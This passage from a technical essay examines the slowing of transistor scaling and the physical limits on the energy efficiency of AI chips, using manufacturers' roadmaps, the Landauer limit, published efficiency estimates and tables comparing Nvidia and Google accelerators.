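Stacked transistors, or CFETs, also save area. Digital circuits combine n-type and p-type transistors, which now sit side by side. A CFET puts one on top of the other. I-Connect007's *Intel Demonstrates Breakthroughs in Next-Generation Transistor Scaling for Future Nodes* reports that Intel showed such a pair in 2023 at a gate pitch of 60 nanometres. A year later, TSMC described a working inverter, the simplest logic circuit, at 48 nanometres. IRDS expected stacking to reach production in 2028, but Tom's Hardware reports that imec, a Belgian research centre that develops processes with the major chipmakers, now expects it around 2033.

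Stacking fits more transistors into each square millimetre of chip without greatly reducing the energy each one uses, so it makes the heat problem worse. In 2020, IRDS projected that transistors in 2034 could reach a clock speed of 2.9 gigahertz, but would average only 0.8 gigahertz if power density stayed constant. AI chips can put many slow transistors to better use than most processors can. IRDS also saw no long-term way to keep lowering power except with transistors that turn on more sharply than the 60-millivolt thermal limit allows. Some experimental designs do this by deliberately using tunnelling, but IRDS judged that most of the candidates could not match ordinary transistors' performance at normal voltages.

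### The current pace

By manufacturers' own figures, each new node still saves a good deal of power but adds little density. TSMC claims that N2 uses 25 to 30 percent less power than N3 at the same speed, or runs 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power, and fits about 15 percent more transistors on a typical chip. It claims that A16 uses 15 to 20 percent less power than an enhanced N2 and is up to 10 percent denser. For A14, planned for 2028, TSMC promises up to 30 percent less power than N2 and over 20 percent more logic density. A13, due in 2029, reduces chip area by only 6 percent compared with A14, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*. Intel claims up to 15 percent more performance per watt and 30 percent more density for 18A than for its older Intel 3 process.

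Imec's 2026 roadmap, as reported by Tom's Hardware, extends further into the future. It gives the gate pitch and the height of a standard cell, the ready-made block of transistors that designers use to build logic. Multiplying the two gives the area of a basic unit of logic, which the last column of the table uses to compare densities.

| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density relative to N2 |
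|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | In production | 48 | 132 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

The gain for A14 agrees with TSMC's own figure. Over the whole period of about 13 years, density rises a little more than threefold, doubling every seven to eight years. At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, it would rise about 90-fold. Smaller gate pitches contribute a factor of only 1.2, and shorter cells contribute 2.6, with stacking responsible for much of that from A7 onwards. The final gate pitch of 39 nanometres is almost the same as the 38 that IRDS gave as the limit in 2020.

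On-chip memory has shrunk even less than logic. Processors keep the numbers they are working on in SRAM, a fast memory that normally uses six transistors per bit. Fukuzaki found in *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* that SRAM had fallen behind logic since 2018. Logic designers could save area by using fewer fins per transistor, but this is not possible in SRAM cells. TSMC's N5 process and the main version of N3 have the same SRAM cell size, 0.021 square micrometres, and N2 reduces it to about 0.0175.

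SRAM takes up a large part of many AI chips, so this reduces the benefit of each new node. If half a chip is logic and half is SRAM, and only the logic becomes 1.6 times as dense, the same design still takes up 81 percent of its former area. Stacked transistors may help too, since IRDS expects them to shrink SRAM cells significantly.

Cost has improved least, although estimates differ. The Asterisk essay uses figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies to argue that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28-nanometre node, and has risen since. According to New Electronics' *A question of scale*, the chip-design software company Synopsys estimated that wafers would become 13 percent more expensive with each node while the cost per transistor fell by 32 percent.

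The Synopsys estimate has the cost per transistor falling by 32 percent with each node while the cost of a wafer rises by 13 percent, which requires each node to fit 66 percent more transistors on a wafer (1.13 / 1.66 = 0.68). TSMC and imec now expect gains of only 20 to 30 percent in most generations. If a wafer holds 20 percent more transistors and costs 13 percent more, the cost per transistor falls by only 6 percent, and if the wafer costs over 20 percent more, the cost per transistor rises. Moore's law has therefore nearly ended when measured by transistors at a given cost, even though density continues to rise.

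### A cliff or another false alarm

Constantin concluded that transistors had less than a decade of shrinking left. Besides the minimum gate length, she pointed to lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon with light. Its resolution depends on the light's wavelength, and she cited Gargini's prediction that it would reach its limit around 2029.

The smallest line that a lithography machine can print is about k₁ × wavelength / NA, where NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect and k₁ is at least 0.25. Today's extreme ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With a realistic k₁ of 0.3, machines with an NA of 0.33 print lines about 12 nanometres wide, and newer "High-NA" machines, with an NA of 0.55, print lines about 7 nanometres wide. Manufacturers can also expose a layer twice to get finer patterns. Gargini himself wrote in 2023 that double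 exposure and higher-NA optics would support scaling beyond 2030. Imec's later nodes may need machines with a still higher NA, so further shrinking will probably become expensive before lithography makes it impossible.

Some of Constantin's hopes for other routes also look too high. She expected three-dimensional designs and advanced packaging to improve transistor density at least tenfold by 2030, partly because of an Intel announcement. A 2022 Intel release does describe a tenfold gain, but in the density of the bonds that join separate chips. In Imec's roadmap, logic density rises about 1.5-fold by 2030 or 2031. Stacking several chips in one package adds transistors, but it also adds silicon to pay for and heat to remove.

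The case against an imminent end to transistor shrinking rests on the industry's record. Intel's 4004 of 1971 had about 190 transistors per square millimetre, and Apple's M1 of 2020 had about 134 million, a doubling every 2.5 years on average. AI chips kept up that pace until recently. Nvidia fitted 21.1 billion transistors into 815 square millimetres in its V100 GPU of 2017, and 80 billion into almost the same area in the H100 of 2022, a doubling every 2.6 years. Experts forecast an end several times during that half-century, and anyone who treated Mead's limit as final, or believed the warnings of the late 1990s, would have stopped expecting progress decades too early.

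One of these forecasts, from an early IRDS white paper, is recent enough to compare with current dimensions. It predicted that ordinary shrinking would last until 2024, with gate length stopping at 12 nanometres and gate pitch at 24, as Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reported. The 2020 edition moved the end of shrinking in two dimensions to 2031 and raised the final gate pitch to 38 nanometres. Transistors were still shrinking after 2024 partly because they had shrunk more slowly than the white paper predicted.

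Another reason past false alarms are weaker evidence than they seem is that Mead's warning helped prompt the research that found a way around his limit. The progress that followed therefore does not mean that engineers can ignore such limits. Newer replacements also do less than earlier ones. High-k insulators and FinFETs let designers keep shrinking transistors, whereas stacking mainly fits more of them into the same area.

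Transistors have kept improving since the essay appeared, but more slowly than before. Of the three leading manufacturers, TSMC and Samsung began mass-producing 2 nm chips in 2025, and Intel introduced its 18A process the same year. *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm* (Hiramoto and Wakabayashi, 2024) concludes that progress may slow down but will not stop soon. If manufacturers keep to their plans, the objection's first claim, that transistors stop improving, is therefore false for at least the next decade, though the improvement is much slower than Moore's law.

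Power is improving faster than density. If TSMC meets its targets, the same circuit at the same speed will use about half as much power in A14 as in N3, since 0.72 × 0.7 is about 0.5. That halving takes five to six years because new generations now arrive about every three years instead of every two. At that rate, better transistors would multiply operations per joule by about 1.3 every two years, slightly less than the factor of 1.4 from shrinking them every two years at a fixed voltage.

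## How many operations a joule can buy

Better transistors still reduce the energy of each operation, though more slowly than they once did, and physical limits determine how long this can continue. Present chips are millions of times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit on erasing information would allow, but the technology they use has less room to improve. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the efficiency of such chips could still rise about 200-fold over Nvidia's H100. With a newer chip and different assumptions about wires, their model gives gains from about 30-fold to 560-fold.

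### The heat released by erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. A box containing a single gas molecule shows where the minimum comes from. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule's position stores the bit, with left for 0 and right for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule on the left, whichever side it started on. A machine can do this by removing the partition and pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

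One molecule at temperature T exerts an average pressure of k_B T / V in a volume V. If the piston moves slowly, the work it does is the sum of pressure times change in volume:

**W = ∫ (k_B T / V) dV, from half the box to the whole box = k_B T ln 2**

The temperature has not changed, so the molecule has the same average energy as before, and all of the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, k_B T ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joule. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

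Forethought converts this into FLOP per joule by counting the bits that an operation erases. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, which erases 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. Rounding the total to ten bits gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. A GPU in one of Nvidia's GB200 systems performs about 4.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in FP8, roughly seven million times less than the limit.

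### Why a switch needs more than the minimum

A chip could not work at the Landauer limit, because heat would constantly flip its bits. A bit keeps its value only while an energy barrier separates 0 from 1. Each time thermal motion could push the bit over a barrier of height E, the probability that it does is about exp(−E / k_B T). If the barrier is n times the Landauer limit, that probability is exp(−n ln 2), or 2⁻ⁿ.

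With an energy barrier at the limit, the bit flips on half of its chances. At ten times the limit, it flips on one chance in 1,024, which is still far too often. If each of an H100's 80 billion transistors has one chance to flip per cycle of its 1.83-gigahertz clock, the chip has 4.6 × 10²⁷ chances in a year. Keeping it to about one error a year requires a barrier 92 times the limit. Error correction, or software that tolerates mistakes, would allow a lower barrier. Ho and colleagues therefore allow for one to two orders of magnitude above the minimum.

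An experiment by Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) illustrates the trade-off between energy and reliability. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, they stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. They used an oscillating current to push the vortex back and forth between two resting places, and calculated the work from how far its motion lagged behind the push. In one pair of resting places, the work per cycle was only about four times the Landauer limit at that temperature, but the barrier was so low that the vortex also hopped across without being pushed, at a measurable rate. For the pair that took the most work, they estimated from simulations that the vortex would hop spontaneously once every 10⁴⁵ seconds.

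### The energy of a whole operation

Ho and colleagues set out to find the ceiling for ordinary processors to within an order of magnitude. They consider digital chips that use electric charge, erase information as they work, and keep memory separate from logic, which describes almost every processor now in use. They assume a 4-bit number format, since shorter numbers need less energy and the aim is an upper bound. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

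**energy per operation = Q × N_T + C × L × N × V²**

Q is the energy to switch one transistor and N_T is the number of transistors that switch per operation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the supply voltage. The maximum FLOP per joule is one divided by the energy per operation. The table gives the range for each input and its geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of its two ends.

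| Input | Optimistic end | Pessimistic end | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Transistors switched, N_T | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires charged, N | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

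The paper starts its estimate of the energy per switch, Q, from the Landauer limit, which it gives as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joule at 300 kelvin. That figure is k_B T without the factor of ln 2. The error hardly matters, because the range for Q comes from earlier studies, which put the minimum energy of a switch at about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joule. The table uses a slightly wider range, about 10 to 350 times the correct limit.

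The transistor count comes from a published design for a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. It has 16 AND gates with 6 transistors each, 8 full adders with 28 each and 4 half adders with 12 each, for a total of 368. Ho and colleagues reduce this to 300, because designers can usually save some by optimising the circuit as a whole. In a typical circuit only about 10 percent of the transistors switch in a given cycle, which gives the low figure of 30.

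The high figure of 3,000 allows for control circuits and other overheads, estimated from the H100. Dividing the H100's transistors by the operations it completes per clock cycle gives 148,000 transistors per FP16 operation. If a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, each operation uses about 49,000. A bare 16-bit multiplier should need about 16 × 300 = 4,800, since the size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. The H100 therefore uses about ten times the minimum.

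### Why wires matter so much

A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but a metre of wire has almost the same capacitance however thin it is. Ho and colleagues found that this capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, while the total length of wire on a chip grew to kilometres. Wires already accounted for about half of the switching power in a processor studied in 2004. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) reports that transistors and wires each use up to about half of the energy in modern chips.

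Moving data farther takes more energy. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, an FP16 operation takes about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joule), sending one bit across the chip takes 600, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as using it in one operation.

The low ends of the ranges for the wire inputs require large advances. A tenfold cut in capacitance per metre would take more than better insulation, since Ho and colleagues expect new insulators to reduce it by at most a factor of four. The wire length of 12.5 nanometres is based on transistors 2.5 nanometres across with gates half a nanometre long, about a tenth of the length at which tunnelling makes silicon transistors leak badly.

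Voltage has the largest effect, because the formula squares it. Lowering it from 0.6 volts to 0.1 cuts the energy of every wire 36-fold. In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but the current through it when on would be only about four times the current when off. Earlier studies that Ho and colleagues draw on found that energy per operation was lowest at about 0.2 volts, because circuits run more slowly at lower voltages and so leak for longer during each operation. Another study put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to limit leakage and 0.3 to drive enough current.

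The model leaves out leakage. Older flat transistors leaked about 10 nanoamperes each, and 80 billion of them at 0.65 volts would waste 520 watts, most of an H100's 700-watt thermal design power. But Ho and colleagues calculate a leakage of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ ampere for a low-leakage FinFET, which brings the total down to a hundredth of a watt. Fast chips leak more. Horowitz and colleagues found that the best balance for older chips had leakage at 30 percent of switching power, and leakage at that level would lower the ceiling by less than a quarter. That is small compared with the other uncertainties, though the reduction may be larger near 0.1 volts, where leakage rises relative to switching.

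### The 200-fold estimate

With each input at the midpoint of its range, transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joule per operation and wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, for a ceiling of about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues also draw each input at random from its range many times, treating equal ratios as equally likely and allowing for unknown correlations between the inputs. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, which is lower than the midpoint figure because the larger of the two energies largely determines each result. The standard deviation is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so one standard deviation either side of the mean spans about 9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

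The range printed for wires alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, comes from multiplying by V, but the formula requires V², which gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. Ho and colleagues use about 10¹⁹ for the best case when they discuss leakage, so the mistake may be confined to the printed range.

Comparing the ceiling with the H100 requires an assumption about number formats, because the ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule is for FP4, while the H100's figure of about 1.4 × 10¹² is for FP16. Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so an FP16 operation uses 16 times as much energy as an FP4 one. Dividing the ceiling by 16 gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's figure.

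Real chips gain much less from shorter numbers than the square rule predicts. The GPU in a GB200 system doubles its rated speed each time the number of bits halves, reaching about 10¹⁶ operations per second in FP4, four times its FP16 rate. Multipliers may follow the square rule, but the energy of moving and storing numbers is closer to proportional to their length. At 1,200 watts, the GPU's FP4 rating comes to 8.3 × 10¹² operations per joule. The ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ is about 560 times higher. Converting the ceiling to FP16 with the square rule reduces the gap to 140-fold. The FP4 comparison is better because it doesn't need a conversion, but 4-bit arithmetic is too imprecise for some work.

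The midpoints for wires are harder to defend than the choice of number format. The pessimistic values in the table are also the industry's projections for about 2037: 0.6 volts, a gate pitch of 38 nanometres and no fall in capacitance per metre. With those values and 300 wires per operation, each operation uses 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ joule in the wires alone, which lowers the ceiling to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FP4 operations per joule, about 29 times the GB200 figure. Even this ceiling is generous, because transistors running at 0.6 volts would use more than the thermal minimum.

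Other specialists also expect less than a 200-fold gain. A presentation from Sandia National Laboratories (2023) estimated that conventional chips were within about a factor of ten of the ultimate limit on their low-level energy efficiency. Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, find that the industry's roadmaps show diminishing returns in the efficiency of individual logic gates. Frank works for Vaire, a company that develops an alternative to conventional chips, so he has a commercial interest in low limits for conventional ones. The estimates also differ in what they measure, since a limit on gates leaves out savings from simpler control circuits, which could reduce the number of transistors that switch in each operation.

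The largest omission works in the opposite direction. Ho and colleagues include only the wires inside the arithmetic unit in their estimate of wire length, and ignore the trip to memory. At their ceiling, an operation takes 0.21 femtojoules. Fetching a 4-bit number from main memory at today's 5,000 femtojoules per bit would take 20,000 femtojoules, so the chip would have to use each number about 94,000 times for arithmetic to account for even half the energy. Training can reuse numbers heavily because many examples pass through the same weights, but few workloads reuse them that much. Memory would have to improve along with arithmetic for the ceiling to matter in practice.

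### When chips would reach the ceiling

If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, as it has recently, a 207-fold gain takes ln(207) / ln(1.4), or about 16 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the ceiling around 2038. Ho and colleagues also cite a slower trend, in which GPU efficiency in a 32-bit format doubled every 2.7 years. The next table uses both rates and counts from 2025 for the GB200.

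| Starting chip and ceiling | Remaining gain | At 40% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, as in the original estimate | 207 | 2038 | 2043 |
| GB200, FP4 rating | 560 | 2044 | 2050 |
| GB200, projected wires and voltage | 29 | 2035 | 2038 |

Because growth compounds, a large error in the ceiling only slightly changes the date it is reached. At 40 percent growth a year, an error of a factor of five, which is one standard deviation in the model, shifts that date by less than five years.

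These dates are based on steady progress up to the ceiling, but progress would probably slow as the easier savings ran out. Efficiency gains from transistors alone are already well behind the trend. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM has demonstrated a process it calls "sub-1 nanometer", with up to 70 percent better energy efficiency than the 2 nm chip it showed in 2021. That is about 11 percent a year, and at that rate a 207-fold gain would take 50 years. Over the five years between the two demonstrations, the 40 percent trend would have produced a 5.4-fold gain, so other changes would have had to provide the remaining factor of about 3.2. IBM expects chips made with the new process to reach the market in as little as five years.

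Shorter number formats have been one of those changes, and the room to shorten them is running out too, since a 4-bit number can be halved only twice. The remaining savings would have to come from lower voltages, shorter wires and less overhead per operation.

Even the lowest of these ceilings leaves room for energy per operation to fall, contrary to the objection. With a 29-fold gain, a one-gigawatt site would do in two weeks what it now does in a year. But engineers may not achieve even that, and a ceiling reached in the 2030s would still matter to anyone who expects AI to need many more decades of growth in computing.

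### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle use less energy. Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts that Landauer considered this idea and gave it up, because a record of every step would soon fill the machine's memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem by having the computer run a calculation forwards, save the answer, and then run it backwards, which clears the record without erasing information.

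A reversible chip must also recover the electrical energy stored in its capacitors, which ordinary circuits turn into heat. Instead of connecting a capacitor straight to the supply, a circuit can raise the voltage gradually over a time t. If R is the resistance in the path, the loss while charging is about

**(R C / t) × C V², when t is much longer than R C**

and the circuit can return most of the stored energy to the supply by lowering the voltage just as slowly. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss tenfold. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing such circuits, also puts the exchange of speed for energy at roughly one for one. It adds that charge can flow back only if the circuit un-computes its intermediate results, which takes extra wiring and extra steps.

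Vaire has built a chip called Ice River on this principle. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30 percent less energy in an August 2025 test than a regular chip did for the same computation. That saving equals about one year of progress at the recent rate. The chip was mainly a test of the on-chip power supply that recycles the energy. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, that the company had deliberately kept the logic simple, with shift registers and adders, and would aim for competitive performance in its second chip.

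Slow operation is a serious drawback while chips cost more than the electricity they use. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the cost of its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If an adiabatic version cost the same and ran ten times slower, buyers would need ten to match one H100, spending an extra $270,000 to save at most $2,700. This comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because the price of an H100 includes a large markup over its manufacturing cost. Adiabatic chips also run cooler, so manufacturers could pack them more tightly. But Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that this would also raise the cost.

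### Analog and in-memory chips

A chip that does arithmetic where it stores its numbers saves the energy of fetching them. An analog version stores each neural network weight as a physical property of a component, such as its capacitance. Applying input voltages to many capacitors joined to one wire produces a voltage that depends on the weighted sum of the inputs, so one step replaces many multiplications and additions.

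Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, combined this method with adiabatic switching. Their chip used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent capacitor design without energy recovery. It has 16 artificial neurons, runs at 1 megahertz, and classifies 8-by-8-pixel black-and-white images as arrows pointing up, down, left or right. The researchers made it with an old 130-nanometre process, so it shows that the method works but not that it could beat a modern accelerator.

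Precision is the main obstacle for analog chips. Raghav and colleagues' chips classified over 95 percent of the images correctly, compared with 98.65 percent for the original software. Nearly all the errors arose when the two voltages that a neuron compares were almost equal, so small manufacturing differences could change the result. Large networks pass signals through many more layers and may need finer distinctions. The chips' weights were also permanent, whereas an AI model's weights change constantly during training.

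Another approach uses thermal noise to compute. AI programs often look for a probable answer, and the noise can supply the randomness that such a search needs. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that researchers from the company Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have designed a "thermodynamic" computer that could do some AI calculations with up to 10,000 times less energy. That figure comes from simulations, and a commercial chip appears to be years away.

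### Optical chips

The measured efficiency of optical processors is no better than that of GPUs, even though light can pass through an optical circuit with little loss and interference between beams can carry out a matrix multiplication on the way. The review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes a processor by Ahmed and colleagues that runs language and image models and does 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electronic power. That is 0.84 trillion operations per joule, although a table in the review misprints it as 65.5 trillion. The review lists another optical accelerator from 2025 at 2.38 trillion operations per joule. A GPU in a GB200 system does 4.2 trillion per joule in FP8.

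Most of the energy goes into converting numbers between electrical and optical form. *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation* (2026) gives an example of a system with four converters, each performing 128 billion conversions a second at one picojoule (10⁻¹² joule) per conversion. The converters draw 512 of the system's 520 milliwatts and limit its projected efficiency to about 3 trillion operations per joule. Removing them would raise the projection to about 200 trillion, but would require a new kind of optical converter.

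Reusing each converted number many times would spread the energy used for conversion over more operations. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) concludes from a model of complete systems that conversion and modulation will dominate the total energy unless designers reuse converted numbers, lower the precision or convert less often. Reuse works best when the weights stay fixed for a long time, so it suits a finished model better than one in training.

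### Superconducting chips

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and switch with very little energy, but they must be cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero. The Landauer limit is 71 times lower at 4.2 kelvin than at 300 kelvin, but pumping the heat back up to 300 kelvin multiplies the total energy used by at least 71, so even an ideal refrigerator would exactly cancel the advantage at that limit. Real refrigerators need several times more energy than an ideal one.

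Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable superconducting neuron with dual-timescale plasticity for ultra-efficient neuromorphic computing*, built a working core with a four-by-four grid of artificial synapses, which store their weights as electric currents. It correctly classified four-pixel images and a small standard dataset of flower measurements. For a larger version, the researchers project 9.3 × 10¹³ synaptic operations per joule, at least 144 times as many as the best conventional brain-inspired chips. Including the energy for cooling, at a realistic factor of 300, reduces this to 3.1 × 10¹¹, about half the figure for those conventional chips.

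Superconducting logic can also be adiabatic. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 adder that released only 24 k_B T per junction, the superconducting counterpart of a transistor. At 4.2 kelvin, that is 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joule, less than the Landauer limit at room temperature. The same 300-fold allowance for cooling raises this to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joule, within the range that Ho and colleagues give for the best possible conventional switches.

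## Power and performance of successive AI accelerators

Physics leaves room for the energy of each operation to fall, and it has fallen in Nvidia's leading data-centre GPUs even as the chips have drawn more power. The 2017 model drew 300 watts, and its 2026 successor draws up to 2,300. Over the same period, the energy of a 16-bit operation fell by about three-quarters, from 2.4 picojoules to less than 0.6. All of that fall came before 2025, and the gains since then have been in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

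### Ratings from 2017 to 2026

The table gives rated speeds, in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs and for Ironwood, a recent Google TPU.

| Accelerator | Year | Process node | Thermal design power (W) | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 300 | 0.125 | – | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 400 | 0.31 | – | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 4 nm | 700 | 0.99 | 2.0 | – |
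| B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | 1,200 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| B300 | 2025 | 4 nm | 1,400 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15 |
| Ironwood (TPU) | 2025 | Not published | About 1,080 | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 2,300 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 35 |

The V100's speed and power come from Nvidia's *Tesla V100 Data Sheet* (2018), and Rubin's speeds from Nvidia's current specifications. The B200 row describes the version in GB200 systems; Nvidia also sells a slower 1,000-watt version. Google does not publish a thermal design power for Ironwood, but says that a group of 9,216 chips draws nearly 10 megawatts. That is about 1,080 watts per chip, including some shared equipment.

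Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reported that Nvidia had raised the power of its Rubin chip from 1,800 watts to 2,300. According to *Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, both figures are settings on the same chip, and customers choose between them in software. The higher setting increases the power of a whole rack by 20 percent but its performance by much less. Several large operators already run their GPUs below full power for this reason.

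All the speeds in the table are "dense", meaning the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Earlier GPUs could skip them only if programmers forced half the values in a model to zero, and Chu and colleagues report that few did so because it made models less accurate. Rubin detects zeros as the data passes through, and Nvidia's rating of 50 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second counts the multiplications it skips. Many engineers doubt that real models will come close to that speed.

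Comparing one chip's dense rating with another's sparse rating is misleading. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* put Rubin's FP8 speed at 1.6 times the B300's, which is right only if the B300 figure is the sparse rating. Rubin's dense FP8 speed is 3.5 times the B300's.

The next table shows each chip's speed divided by its power, in trillions (10¹²) of operations per joule. The last column shows the speed of the chip's main memory divided by the chip's power.

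| Accelerator | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory traffic (gigabytes per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.42 | – | – | 3.0 |
| A100 | 0.78 | – | – | 3.9 |
| H100 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| B300 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Ironwood (TPU) | 2.1 | 4.3 | – | 6.8 |
| Rubin | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

FP16 operations per joule have decreased slightly since the B200. The B300 has the same FP16 speed as the B200 but draws 200 watts more, because Nvidia used the new version to add FP4 performance. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the B200 in FP16 but draws 1.9 times the power. At its 1,800-watt setting, Rubin keeps at least 83 percent of its speed and performs between 1.9 and 2.2 trillion FP16 operations per joule, about the same as the B200. The real figures may be a little better, since a chip doing only FP16 work may not reach its full rated power.

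Power per chip was fairly steady before this period. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Volta Tesla V100 Cards Detailed* lists four generations of Nvidia GPUs ending with the V100, and their power rose only from 235 watts to 300. The V100 was a single piece of silicon, or die, of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print at once. Rubin has two dies of about that size. It uses about 1.4 watts per square millimetre, nearly four times the V100's 0.37, counting memory power in both cases. Under Dennard scaling, power per square millimetre would have stayed the same.

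### Where the gains since the H100 came from

Rubin's FP4 speed is 17.7 times the H100's FP8 speed, and its power is 3.3 times as high, so it does 5.4 times as many operations per joule. The next table splits this gain into four factors that multiply together, and does the same for comparisons within a single number format.

| H100 to Rubin | FP16 to FP16 | FP8 to FP8 | FP8 to FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
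| Gain in speed | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 |
| Increase in power | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| **Gain in operations per joule** | **1.2** | **2.7** | **5.4** |
| From the number format | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| From the process node | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| From silicon area | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From design and clock speed | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The process-node figure is an estimate. TSMC advertised that its first 3 nm process uses 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed than its 5 nm process, which is closely related to the one used for the H100. A 30 percent saving multiplies operations per joule by about 1.4. Nvidia uses customised processes, so the real gain could be somewhat higher or lower.

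The larger silicon area explains much of the extra speed but none of the gain in efficiency, because two dies do twice the work of one for twice the power. Nvidia could have saved energy by spreading the work over the larger area and slowing the clock, but it raised the clock from 1.83 to 2.38 gigahertz. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which probably explains why Rubin's FP16 arithmetic has gained less efficiency than its process node alone should provide.

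Dividing out the other factors leaves a design factor of 1.9 in FP8 and FP4. Each of the many cores in an Nvidia GPU contains a tensor core, a circuit that multiplies matrices. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin has 224 cores to the B200's 160, runs at a 25 percent higher clock speed, and does twice as many FP4 multiplications per core per clock cycle. Multiplied together, these differences give the 3.5-fold increase in FP4 speed. Nvidia doubled the width of the tensor cores for FP4 and FP8 only. This spreads the energy used to fetch instructions and run the rest of the core over more arithmetic in those two formats, but not in FP16.

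The share of the efficiency gain that comes from shorter number formats depends on the starting format. Operations per joule rise 10.8-fold from the H100's FP16 to Rubin's FP4, and the shorter format accounts for all but a factor of 1.2 of that. A developer whose model has to run in 16 bits has gained very little energy efficiency in four years.

### The 40 percent trend

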